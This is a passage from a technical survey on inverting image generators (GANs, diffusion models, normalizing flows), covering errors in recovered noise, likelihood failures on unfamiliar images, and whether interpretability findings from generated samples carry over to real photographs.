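On faces, fixed-point iteration had a reconstruction error about 1,500 times smaller than DDIM inversion's, but its latent error was higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.80. The recovered noise was hardly closer to the original than a map of zeros, and it had a visible outline around the person's head. The self-interpolation error was almost three times that of DDIM inversion. The generator G(z) = z² behaves similarly, because the codes −1 and 1 both produce 1, but the code halfway between them produces 0.

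Zeng and colleagues conclude that fixed-point methods reconstruct images better than DDIM inversion but do worse on the other two measures. Their figures support this only for faces. On bedrooms, fixed-point iteration reduced the latent error from 0.60 to 0.15, and on churches it also improved both measures. So reconstructing an image accurately doesn't generally conflict with recovering its noise accurately. The face results still show that an almost perfect reconstruction can come from badly wrong noise.

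The researchers developed the hybrid method after noticing that DDIM inversion is least accurate in its first steps, nearest the finished image, even with 1,000 steps. The method uses gradient descent for the first step, to find a slightly noisy image that one denoising step would turn into the given image. It uses fixed-point iteration for the remaining steps, where gradient descent works badly for reasons the researchers could not explain. The hybrid method had the lowest latent error for all three models, but it takes 76 seconds per image, compared with 1.5 seconds for DDIM inversion.

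### Traces of the image in the noise

Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, studied the source of these errors. They generated images with seven diffusion models, inverted them with DDIM and looked for correlations in the recovered noise. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations within patches of 8 by 8 positions. Random noise scores about 0.04 on this measure, rather than zero, because some pairs of values correlate by chance.

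The recovered noise scored between 0.10 and 0.50 for six of the models. DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works directly on pixels, scored highest, while Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.16. The exception was a model of faces, which scored 0.045. The subject alone can't explain the difference, because Zeng and colleagues got their worst results on faces. Their face model works on pixels, whereas this one denoises compressed images.

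The errors were largest where the image was smooth, as in a clear sky or a plain wall. For DeepFloyd IF, the recovered noise had a standard deviation of 0.46 in smooth areas and 0.72 elsewhere, when both should have been 1. All seven models showed this pattern, but the size of the effect is less certain. For DiT, a model that generates images by category, the reported standard deviation of 0.43 in smooth areas implies an average error of at least 0.37 if the values centre on zero, as they should, but the reported error is 0.12.

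The model with a standard deviation of 0.1 may explain the pattern. Neighbouring pixels in a sky differ very little, so the generator shrinks a wide range of noise into slight differences of colour. Inversion magnifies those differences again, along with its own errors.

To find out when the errors arise, Staniszewski and colleagues started each inversion step from the exact noisy image saved during generation, so that earlier errors could not carry over. For DiT, the first 5 of 50 steps accounted for 60% of the error in smooth areas and 45% elsewhere. Taking more steps reduced the correlations but did not remove them. For DeepFloyd IF, the correlation score fell from 0.50 with 100 steps to 0.25 with 1,000. They also found correlations in noise recovered from FLUX, a rectified flow model.

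Their editing experiment directly tests premise 2. They generated an image from one prompt and inverted it, then generated images from a second prompt, starting once from the original noise and once from the recovered noise. Both noises reproduce the first image at least approximately, so a finding about the effect of changing the prompt should apply equally to both.

Changing the prompt had less effect when generation started from the recovered noise than from the original noise. CLIP, a network that compares images with text, scored how well each result matched the prompts. With DeepFloyd IF, the match to the new prompt was 0.649 from the original noise and 0.614 from the recovered noise, while the match to the old prompt rose from 0.273 to 0.353. The recovered noise preserved more of the first image, especially its plain backgrounds. The difference was smaller for DiT, but for FLUX the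 match to the new prompt was 31% lower from the recovered noise. Measuring a prompt's effect on ordinary samples would therefore overestimate its effect on images inverted in this way.

### When part of the code is random

Two earlier inversion methods penalize correlated noise, but the penalties had little effect in either study. Staniszewski and colleagues propose replacing the first 4% of the inversion steps with random noise. The program mixes the image with a little noise, as in training, and runs DDIM inversion from there.

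For Stable Diffusion XL, this lowered the correlation score from 0.16 to 0.09, close to the 0.08 for random noise in that test. The match to a new prompt rose from 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original noise. The reconstruction's PSNR fell from 27.6 to 25.7 decibels. Staniszewski and colleagues call the loss minor, which is reasonable for this model but less so for DiT, where the LPIPS distance nearly doubled from 0.063 to 0.125. *SSI-DM* (2026) also adds noise at the start and describes a trade-off between faithful reconstruction and Gaussian codes. In its examples, too little noise leaves artefacts, and too much moves the reconstruction away from the original.

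A little noise near the image can make up a large part of the final code. In the one-number model, suppose the program replaces x with 0.995x + 0.1ε, where ε is a random draw. At this stage the data have a standard deviation of about 0.141, so ideal inversion divides by 0.141. For a data point whose original code was z, the new code is

0.71z + 0.71ε

Half of the new code's variance is random. If the data had a standard deviation of 1 instead, the new code would be 0.995z + 0.1ε, and only 1% of its variance would be random. The added noise therefore makes up a larger share of the code where the data vary less, which probably explains why it can restore the noise in a smooth sky without changing the picture much.

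Added noise can hide numerical errors, but it doesn't make an unfamiliar input familiar. In the same calculation, the unfamiliar input x = 1 now has a code of about 7.05 + 0.71ε, which sampling would still never produce, and its reconstruction is about 0.7.

It also means that one image has many codes, a different one for each random draw. Staniszewski and colleagues use this to produce several edits of one photograph. But a researcher who finds a unit active under one draw and inactive under another can't attribute that activity to the photograph. She would have to invert the photograph many times and keep only the findings that hold for most of the codes. Plain DDIM inversion avoids this complication because it always returns the same code, but any error in that code also recurs every time.

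### Photographs have no original noise

The latent error can be calculated only for generated samples. A photograph was not produced from a noise map, so although an ideal continuous sampler assigns it a code, there is no original noise to compare an estimate with. Self-interpolation also needs the original noise, so it has the same limitation.

All of Zeng and colleagues' tests therefore use generated images. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026), which measures the recovery of noise under strong text guidance, also uses generated images. It starts from the compressed image the model computed, which avoids the error of decoding that image into pixels and encoding it again. A photograph exists only as pixels, so the program has to encode it. Staniszewski and colleagues edit photographs, but mostly as illustrations. Their one table on real images covers transferring the style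 of a reference picture, and there the repair raised one measure of similarity to that style from 0.690 to 0.697.

A researcher can still check whether different inversions of a photograph agree. She could recover one code with 50 steps and another with 1,000, then generate an image from the code halfway between them. If both codes reproduce the photograph but the halfway image is corrupted, at least one of them is far from the ideal code. If the halfway image looks right, both codes could still share an error.

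### Exact inversion in normalizing flows

Normalizing flows remove the numerical problem almost entirely. A flow is a generative model made of layers that a program can undo exactly, apart from rounding, so every image has a code and the program can calculate it. Flows also allow a program to calculate the density of an image x from its code z = f(x), where f is the inverse of the generator. The formula is the earlier relation between density and stretching, in logarithms:

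log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much f expands a small region around the image.

A generative model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in each image, that difference makes the density of the house numbers about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Images of a single uniform colour had an even higher density, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 never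 generates anything that looks like a house number.

As expected, the codes of the house numbers had a slightly lower density than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs, but the volume term outweighed this difference. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow in which the volume term was the same for every image, the house numbers still received higher likelihoods. They attribute this to the lower contrast of the house numbers, whose pixel values have about the same average as those of the photographs but vary less.

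The one-number model behaves the same way if it generates 3,072 independent values. A low-contrast image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a code whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The code is half the typical length, so it has a higher density than practically any sample, although no sample would look like it.

Later papers disagree about the cause. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues blamed the difference between high density and typicality, and proposed a test that rejects images whose density is unusually high or unusually low. The test worked in several difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. Zhang and colleagues instead blamed errors in the trained models. Wang and colleagues found the same failure in a simple multivariate normal distribution, which suggests that the failure doesn't require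 a deep network. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024), Osada, Takahashi and Nishide found evidence in five flow architectures that simpler images have codes in regions of higher density.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained a flow on pictures of clothing and used it to invert a handwritten digit. The digit's edges were recognisable in the code, and became clear when they averaged the codes of 40 copies with slightly different added noise. They attribute this to the flow's layers learning to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works for almost any structured image. Some edges also remained, though less clearly, in the code of a celebrity photograph under a model trained on such photographs.

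A flow's inversion is exact, so an inaccurate search can't explain the visible digit. The code is untypical even though Premise 1 holds perfectly.

### Testing the code of a photograph

Density is no more reliable in diffusion models. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) found that a model assigned very high likelihood to images generated to be unusual. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images with the highest density and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures. Ordinary sampling does not produce these images, and the search found them even when the training data contained nothing similar.

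Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test the recovered code directly. They invert images with models that work like rectified flows. Since a code contains thousands of numbers that should be independent, a single code is enough for a statistical test. They use two:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the code's values with the bell curve.
- The other statistic measures the strength of the patterns at each spatial frequency and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The ratio is about 1 for random noise and higher when some patterns dominate.

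The method flags an image if either result is unusual compared with the results for familiar real images. This baseline is more useful than ideal noise because an imperfect trained model may not map even familiar images to perfectly random codes. In tests where the model was trained on one dataset and the unfamiliar images came from another, the method consistently outperformed the density-based alternatives.

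An earlier detector, DiffPath, assumes the opposite, that diffusion models map even unfamiliar images to approximately normal noise. Bomatter and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of deterministic, reversible paths.

Evidence from DDIM inversion also suggests that unfamiliar content can leave traces in the code. In *InvAD*, Sakai, He and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on features that a recognition network had extracted from images of normal industrial products and medical scans. They then used three inversion steps to find defects in new images. Judged by the overall density of the code, defective images sometimes appeared more normal than intact ones, so they compared the size of the code at different positions. A map of these sizes could help a researcher decide which parts of a photograph to leave out of her analysis, although three steps are too few for an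 accurate reconstruction.

Staniszewski and colleagues found patterned codes even for images that the models had generated, which complicates all such tests. Those patterns can't have come from content unlike the models' samples. If a photograph has an untypical code, the photograph may be unlike the model's samples, or the inversion may have introduced the pattern. To distinguish these, a researcher could use the same program and settings to invert generated images with about as much smooth area as the photograph. If their codes are just as unusual, numerical error is enough to explain the photograph's code. If the photograph's code is clearly more unusual and remains so with smaller steps, the photograph itself is the likelier cause, and findings made on samples may not apply to it.

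Passing the tests is weaker evidence that the recovered noise is right than failing them is that it is wrong. The code of an unfamiliar photograph could have normally distributed values and no visible pattern, just as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. A model trained on churches might have such a code for a wedding party, in a region of the noise space so small that random sampling almost never reaches it.

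## Whether findings about a generator's internals hold on photographs

Researchers usually measure how a generator works using thousands of generated samples, then show a few edited photographs as illustrations. These examples show that an edit can work on a photograph, but not how often it works or whether its effect is as strong as on samples. A few studies have measured effects on photographs, and their results vary with the kind of finding and the inversion method.

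### Units that control objects

The overlap score in *GAN Dissection* identifies units that are active where a table appears, but such a unit might accompany tables without producing them. Bau and colleagues therefore intervened in the generator. They forced a set of units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed high value (insertion) and measured how much of the image the object then covered. The average causal effect of the units on an object class c is

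δ = E[s_c(x_inserted)] − E[s_c(x_ablated)]

where s_c is 1 at any position the segmentation program labels as c and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over random codes and positions. An object usually depends on several units. To find a set with a large effect, they gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that kept the set small.

In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 of the 512 units in one layer erased most of the people from 1,000 samples. Ablating other sets of 20 erased most of the curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it.

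In a generator of church images, the effect of switching on 20 door units depended on the surroundings. Doors appeared on buildings, with a size, angle and style that matched the wall, but not in the sky or on trees.

An average causal effect depends on what the images contain. Suppose insertion produces a door at 40% of positions on buildings and nowhere else. If buildings cover half of a typical sample, the average is 20%. In photographs where buildings cover 80%, it would be 32%, even though the units work the same way. A researcher comparing samples with photographs should therefore compare positions with similar surroundings.

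*GAN Dissection* uses photographs mainly to measure the realism of generated images. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that tended to cause visible flaws, which a person had identified in about ten minutes. The FID between the affected samples and 50,000 real images fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This result is about sets of images, but the same units could help assess the inversion of a single photograph, because a recovered code that makes them unusually active is probably a poor one.

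Bau and colleagues studied generated samples because training an encoder to invert the generator would add complexity and errors. They later used the generator's units to edit photographs in GANPaint, but they adapted the generator to each photograph. The edits therefore don't measure the units' causal effect in the original generator.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports that when the tree units were turned off, the church generator drew walls and windows where the trees had been. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the generator has learned the structure of a scene and not just patterns of visible pixels. Photographs could test this more strictly than samples can. In a sample, any plausible wall counts as a success because there is no actual wall behind the trees. With a real church, a second photograph from another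 angle would show whether the generator had placed the windows correctly.

### Directions for facial attributes

A latent direction is a vector n for which moving the code from z to z + αn changes one property of the image. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) describes InterFaceGAN, a method that finds such directions using labels. Shen, Gu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and scored each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a network trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary.

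They fitted the boundary on 70% of these faces and tested it on the other 30%, and also on the 480,000 faces they had left out:

| Codes on the correct side of the boundary | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| All remaining samples | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The second row is lower partly because it includes ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people, on which the scoring network is unreliable.

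The value of n·z gives a simple check on a recovered code. For a random code, it follows a standard normal distribution, so it lies more than 5 from zero less than once in a million draws. When Shen and colleagues moved codes past 5, the face no longer looked like the same person. If an inverted photograph has a value of 8 for age, the measurements on samples don't cover it. A value of 1 means only that the code is typical in the age direction, and it may still be unusual in some of the 511 other dimensions.

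Directions for different attributes can overlap. The cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49, so moving a code by 1 along the age direction also moves it by 0.49 along the gender direction, and faces tended to become male as they aged. Subtracting the overlap removes this side effect:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂

The extended version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), compares the correlations between attributes in Progressive GAN's samples with those in its training photographs and finds them very close. For example, older men wear glasses more often in both. This finding holds for photographs, but only for the collection as a whole.

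Shen and colleagues inverted individual photographs before editing them. Inversion worked poorly with Progressive GAN, and the generator tended to return Western faces for photographs of East Asian people. The editing directions still worked on these reconstructions, but that shows only that the finding held for faces the generator could produce. Premise 1 failed because those were not the faces in the photographs.

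Shen and colleagues got much better results with StyleGAN, searching in W+ and moving all the layers' vectors in the same direction. Even in the extended version of the paper, however, the real faces appear only as examples. The measurements come from 2,000 generated samples, where an edit in W raised the smile score by 0.50 on average.

### Sorting the codes of photographs

*In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2020) tested the same kind of boundary on 7,000 photographs of faces. Classifiers labelled each photograph for age, gender, eyeglasses and pose. The researchers then inverted the photographs and checked whether each recovered code lay on the matching side of a boundary found by InterFaceGAN.

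They compared two inversion methods. One was the search that Abdal and colleagues used to reproduce cats and cars with a model of faces. The other was their own, which starts from an encoder E that they trained on photographs with the generator fixed. A discriminator pushed the encoder towards codes with realistic outputs. The program then refines each code by gradient descent, with an added penalty:

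2 · ‖z − E(G(z))‖

The penalty is small if the encoder, given the generated image, returns roughly the code that produced it. It therefore discourages codes that reproduce the photograph but are far from what the encoder would return. In the reported examples, removing the penalty gives closer reconstructions but worse edits.

The boundaries sorted codes from the penalised search much more accurately than codes from Abdal and colleagues' search. A later version, *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023), repeats the comparison and also measures reconstruction and editing:

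| Method and subject | Squared error of reconstruction | FID after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Abdal and colleagues' search, faces | 0.026 | 31.56 |
| Penalised search, faces | 0.053 | 17.36 |
| Abdal and colleagues' search, towers | 0.061 | 76.35 |
| Penalised search, towers | 0.087 | 19.87 |
| Abdal and colleagues' search, bedrooms | 0.036 | 67.10 |
| Penalised search, bedrooms | 0.066 | 15.36 |

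The method that matched the photographs more closely produced codes that the boundaries sorted less well. A poor match therefore can't explain the sorting errors, which suggests that premise 2 fails. The FID scores fit this but are weaker evidence, because they measure only how realistic the edited images look.

Unlike a standard StyleGAN, the generators in these experiments received a separate vector for each layer during training, so a code with different vectors for different layers is not unusual for them. The less successful codes must be unusual in some other way, presumably because they contain vectors that the mapping network rarely or never outputs.

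The experiment shows that whether a direction holds on photographs depends on the inversion method. The boundaries' accuracy on photographs appears only as curves for the two methods, with no matching curve for samples, so it's unclear how much accuracy the better method still loses.

### Comparing the same edit on samples and photographs

*StyleFlow* (2020), which describes another method for editing faces, states that editing real images is in principle no different from editing synthetic ones. But it lists as a limitation that edits of real images sometimes contain artefacts that edits of generated images don't. It also says that StyleRig, a competing method, had the most trouble with real images and that the StyleRig paper showed only synthetic ones.

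*User-Controllable Latent Transformer for StyleGAN Image Layout Editing* (2022) reports a more informative failure. When the user drags part of an image, a network called a latent transformer uses the image's code to compute which direction to move that code in. The researchers trained this network on randomly sampled codes. When they gave it codes recovered from photographs, the edited images often contained artefacts.

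As a workaround, they gave the network the average code instead of the photograph's code, then applied the direction it suggested to the photograph's code. The edits then followed the user's input. So the generator could evidently respond to a suitable direction from the recovered code, and much of the trouble came from the network that chose the direction. But when they retrained the network on recovered codes, the faces were often distorted, and they concluded that these codes lie in regions that are harder to edit.

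A fixed direction seems to carry over to photographs more easily than a rule that calculates a new direction from each code. In both cases the direction has to work in the generator, but the rule can also fail by calculating a poor direction from an unfamiliar code.

All these comparisons rest on example images, and they don't separate the effect of inversion from the effect of the photograph. Tov and colleagues isolated the effect of inversion in one example, a generated car that became harder to edit after a search replaced its original code. A fuller test would apply the same edit to three sets of codes: the original codes of samples, codes recovered from those samples, and codes recovered from photographs. Suppose a pose edit turned the head by 15, 13 and 11 degrees respectively. Inversion alone would account for 2 degrees of the loss. The other 2 would come from the photographs, including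 any added difficulty in finding their codes.

### Directions found without labels

InterFaceGAN can find a direction only for an attribute that someone has thought of and can label. Voynov and Babenko (2020) dropped this requirement in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*. Their program generates a pair of images, one from a random code z and one from z plus a multiple ε of one of K candidate directions. A second network sees both images and has to identify the direction and estimate ε. The program trains the directions and the network together, so the directions tend to develop effects that are easy to tell apart.

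Eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision looked at the effect of each direction on ten samples. They counted it as interpretable if it worked consistently and changed a single, easily understood property. Voynov and Babenko also devised a test on real images that requires no inversion:

1. Train a classifier to tell samples that have moved forwards along the direction from samples that have moved backwards.
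2. Use this classifier to divide real images into two groups.
3. Train a new classifier on the two groups of real images.
4. Measure how accurately the new classifier sorts the original samples.

If a direction controls a property that also varies among real images, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit, the new classifier should learn it and sort the samples correctly. Voynov and Babenko compared their directions with random ones:

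| Average over directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable according to people, learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Interpretable according to people, random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy in the real-image test, learned | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy in the real-image test, random | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Human judgments and the real-image test disagree most in the ImageNet column, which is for a generator called BigGAN. People judged the learned directions interpretable far more often than random ones, but the test found no difference. Even for the 50 best-scoring directions, the accuracies were 0.83 and 0.82. The directions may correspond poorly to how photographs vary, or the test may be too crude, because it trains a small classifier for only 100 steps on a very varied collection.

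Moving along one direction in BigGAN's latent space turns the background white without changing the main object. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to label the background in generated images, then trained a segmentation network on those images and labels. On ECSSD, a benchmark of photographs in which people have outlined the main object, the network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with methods that used the same amount of labelling.

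This is a good result on photographs, and it doesn't depend on premises 1 to 3 because the photographs never enter the generator. It shows that the generated objects and outlines resemble real ones closely enough to train another network. It doesn't show that the direction would remove the background from an inverted photograph. The direction has limits even on generated samples. For example, it turned a picture of a coral reef, which has no clear main object, entirely white.

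In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) tested whether directions learned from one category of image work on others. They learned directions from BigGAN's images of bulbuls, a kind of bird, and applied them to other categories. The zoom direction worked on trench coats, and a direction that seated the bird on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up. Directions that transfer in this way are less likely to depend on peculiarities of one set of codes. But BigGAN had trained on all of these categories, and the codes were drawn at random rather than recovered from photographs.

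### Limits set by the training photographs

Even if a direction works on a photograph, its effect may be much weaker than the average on samples. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied how far directions can take an image. They chose simple changes that a program can make directly, such as zooming, shifting and brightening, and looked for the direction w that best imitates each one:

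w* = argmin over w of E[L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α))]

Here edit is the ordinary image operation and α is its strength. Each direction was trained on 20,000 random codes. The directions worked only within limits. A Persian cat grew larger in the image as the code moved along the zoom direction, then stopped growing, and moving too far the opposite way made the image unrealistic. A colour direction turned red sports cars blue but failed on fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the training photographs.

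To test whether these limits came from the training data, they took 100 ImageNet categories. For each one, they measured how widely a property varied among the photographs and how far the direction could shift the property's average, using 200 samples each way. The two measures correlated at 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal position. Variation among the photographs therefore accounts for about a third of the variance between categories in how far brightness could be shifted, and less than a sixth for each of the other properties.

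The correlations support Jahanian and colleagues' claim that the training data limit the edits, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. In a separate experiment, they added shifted, zoomed and rotated copies of handwritten digits to the training data, and the range of successful edits increased. This is more direct evidence of cause, but they couldn't get the method to work on small photographs of animals and vehicles.

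The effect of an edit also depends on how the photograph is already framed. If a cat fills the frame, the generator has little room to enlarge it, so the zoom direction may do almost nothing even if the recovered code is typical. A researcher should compare the photograph with samples framed the same way, since the average over all samples would overestimate the effect.

### A medical example

In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) applied Voynov and Babenko's method to chest CT scans. They trained two generators, a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), on 246,016 slices from 1,010 patients. A VAE trains an encoder and a generator together.

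Eight directions appeared in both models: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and position along the body. One of the researchers, who had no formal training in reading medical images, watched animations of generated slices and named the directions. None of them concerns disease. Schön and colleagues suggest editing real scans as a possible future use.

It would be fairly easy to test Schön and colleagues' models on real scans. The VAE's encoder already gives a code for any slice, although its reconstruction may be imprecise. Because a CT scan is a stack of slices, a researcher could encode one slice, move its code along the direction for position along the body, and compare the result with the patient's actual next slice. Schön and colleagues infer from this direction that the models learned the body's three-dimensional structure from separate slices.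 The comparison would show whether that structure matches an individual patient's anatomy or is only plausible.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of activations and then expands it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, call the activations at the narrowest point "h-space" and edit images by shifting those activations.

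A simple shift has little effect, because a DDIM step uses the predicted noise twice and a change in the prediction largely cancels itself out. Their method, Asyrp, therefore uses the shifted activations h + Δh only to estimate the finished image:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε(h)

Suppose αₜ is 0.50 and αₜ₋₁ is 0.52. If the shift changes the predicted noise by 1, an ordinary DDIM step changes the next image by only 0.03, because contributions of −0.72 and 0.69 nearly cancel. Asyrp keeps only the −0.72, so the edit is about 25 times as strong.

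Kwon and colleagues learn the shift by using CLIP to compare the edited image with a text description. They use 1,000 inverted photographs for attributes that are common in the training data, such as a smile, and 1,000 random noise maps for unusual ones, such as a change of artistic style. The findings for common attributes therefore don't need to be extended from samples to photographs, but they may depend on the particular codes that DDIM inversion produces. Applying the smile shift to samples as well would be a useful check.

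*High-Fidelity Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2023) compares Asyrp with other editors, using a face-recognition network to measure how well each edit preserves the person's identity. This measure is useful for judging an editor, but it doesn't show whether a shift changes a photograph as much as it changes a sample. The paper also notes that Asyrp edits during only part of the denoising run and adds random noise in the final part to improve the picture. Because of this noise, the recovered code no longer determines the whole image.

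Another diffusion editor, prompt-to-prompt, changes a word in the prompt but reuses the attention maps that linked the original words to parts of the picture. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) found that prompt-to-prompt worked better on synthetic images than on real ones, though it sometimes failed on both. The comparison is informal, but it agrees with Staniszewski and colleagues' finding that recovered noise weakens the effect of a new prompt. The same paper also found that keeping the recovered noise close to random noise strengthened edits and removed artefacts in a small model of bedrooms, so at least part of the problem came from inversion.

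### Sparse autoencoders on image generators

A single unit in a diffusion model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by describing each vector of activations a with many features f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = V·f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σfᵢ. The first term keeps the reconstruction â close to a, and the second reduces the number of active features. Instead of using the second term, some versions keep only the k largest features. Each column of V is a direction in activation space. Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

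Much of this work uses generated images for both training and testing, as Yeung and colleagues did in 2026 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from denoising runs and blocked the features for a chosen object or style, so that the model stopped generating it. Generated images are the right test of this method because it aims to change what the model generates, but they would not be enough to support a claim about how the model represents a real photograph of the object.

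In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) instead trained sparse autoencoders on activations recorded from photographs with added noise. Their features therefore describe photographs, and the open question is whether the same features appear when the model generates images.

An autoencoder trained on samples can fail on photographs without any obvious sign. If samples almost never contain bird feeders, training is unlikely to produce a feature for them, and the autoencoder may represent a photographed one as a mixture of "wood" and "bird". The error ‖a − â‖² would probably rise, so a researcher should compare it on samples and photographs at the same noise level. Similar errors would not prove that the features mean the same thing in both. The researcher would also need to check which photographs activate each feature and what changes when it is switched off.

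### Reading activations from a noised photograph

Researchers can avoid inversion by mixing a photograph with random noise, as in training, and running the denoising network once. *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used the resulting activations, called DIFT, to find matching points in two photographs. Given the left ear of a cat in one photograph, the program looks for the position in the other with the most similar activations. On SPair-71k, a benchmark of photographs with hand-marked matching points, DIFT features from Stable Diffusion, which was not trained to match points, were 19 percentage points more accurate than features from DINO, an image network trained without labels, and 14 points more accurate than those from OpenCLIP.

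*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) studied newer models, which use transformers instead of U-Nets. Its method adds a word such as "cat" to the attention layers so that the word collects information from the image without changing the image. It then compares the resulting vector with the vector for each patch of the image to map where the cat is. On a benchmark of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the maps were more accurate than those of earlier methods that also required no extra training.

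These measurements use real images, and premises 1 and 3 pose no problem because the photograph itself goes into the unaltered network. There is also good reason to trust the activations, since a diffusion model trains on noised photographs and a photograph that resembles the training data is the kind of input it has learned to handle. During generation, the network instead receives its own intermediate images, which may contain errors from earlier steps.

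The weakness is that recognising something in a noisy picture is much easier than producing it from pure noise. The one-number model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 shows this. It practically never generates the value 1. Suppose that a researcher nevertheless takes x₀ = 1, adds noise and asks an ideal denoiser for its best estimate of the original. On average over the noise, the answer is

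αₜ · 0.01 / (αₜ · 0.01 + 1 − αₜ)

The estimate is 0.50 when there is little noise (αₜ = 0.99), so half of the unusual value survives. At αₜ = 0.5 it is 0.01, so almost none survives. The activations at low noise can therefore contain clear information about an input that the model would never generate. For example, a model trained on images of churches might respond distinctively to a wedding party in a slightly noisy photograph but never generate a wedding party.

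A high benchmark score also shows only that another program can read the information from the activations, not that the network uses it to generate images. An intervention would be stronger evidence. A researcher could add noise to a photograph of a churchyard, switch off the units that respond to trees while the network denoises it, and compare the result with an unmodified run from the same noisy image.

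The choice of noise level limits this experiment. If a lot of noise is added to the photograph, denoising produces a different picture. SDEdit, which edits images by adding noise and then denoising, has this problem, and *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* found that it struggled to preserve the input's structure. If little noise is added, the trees are still visible in the noisy picture, and only a few denoising steps remain in which switching off the units could remove them.

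## Explaining a classifier's decision on a real image through a generator

A generator can also help explain another network's decisions. Suppose a radiologist wants to know why a classifier calls a chest X-ray abnormal. A heat map can mark the region that influenced the output, but it doesn't show whether the region's size, shape or brightness mattered. A counterfactual image, which is a version of the X-ray changed so that the classifier's output changes, can show this. To make one, a program encodes the X-ray as a latent code, alters the code, generates an image from it and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image has a smaller heart and the classifier calls it normal, heart size presumably influenced the decision.

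*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for a counterfactual image. The classifier should assign it to the target class with high probability, it should look realistic, and it should differ from the original as little as possible. The generator makes the image realistic. A search over the pixels alone tends to find an adversarial example, whose changes alter the classifier's answer but are too faint to see, so they explain nothing to a person.

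The radiologist's conclusion depends on premise 4. In the edited image, the generator has made the heart smaller, but it has also redrawn everything else in the X-ray. The conclusion holds only if this redrawing doesn't change how the classifier treats the image.

### Separating the edit from the reconstruction

The following numbers are invented. A classifier gives the X-ray x a probability of 0.90 of being abnormal. It gives the plain reconstruction x′, with no edit, 0.60, and the version with a smaller heart 0.40. Someone who compares only the first and last numbers will attribute a fall of 0.50 to the heart. But the fall has two parts:

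C(x) − C(x_edit) = [C(x) − C(x′)] + [C(x′) − C(x_edit)]

0.50 = 0.30 + 0.20

The generator caused the first 0.30 of the change in the classifier's output by redrawing the X-ray, and the edit caused only 0.20. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to run the classifier once more, on the unedited reconstruction.

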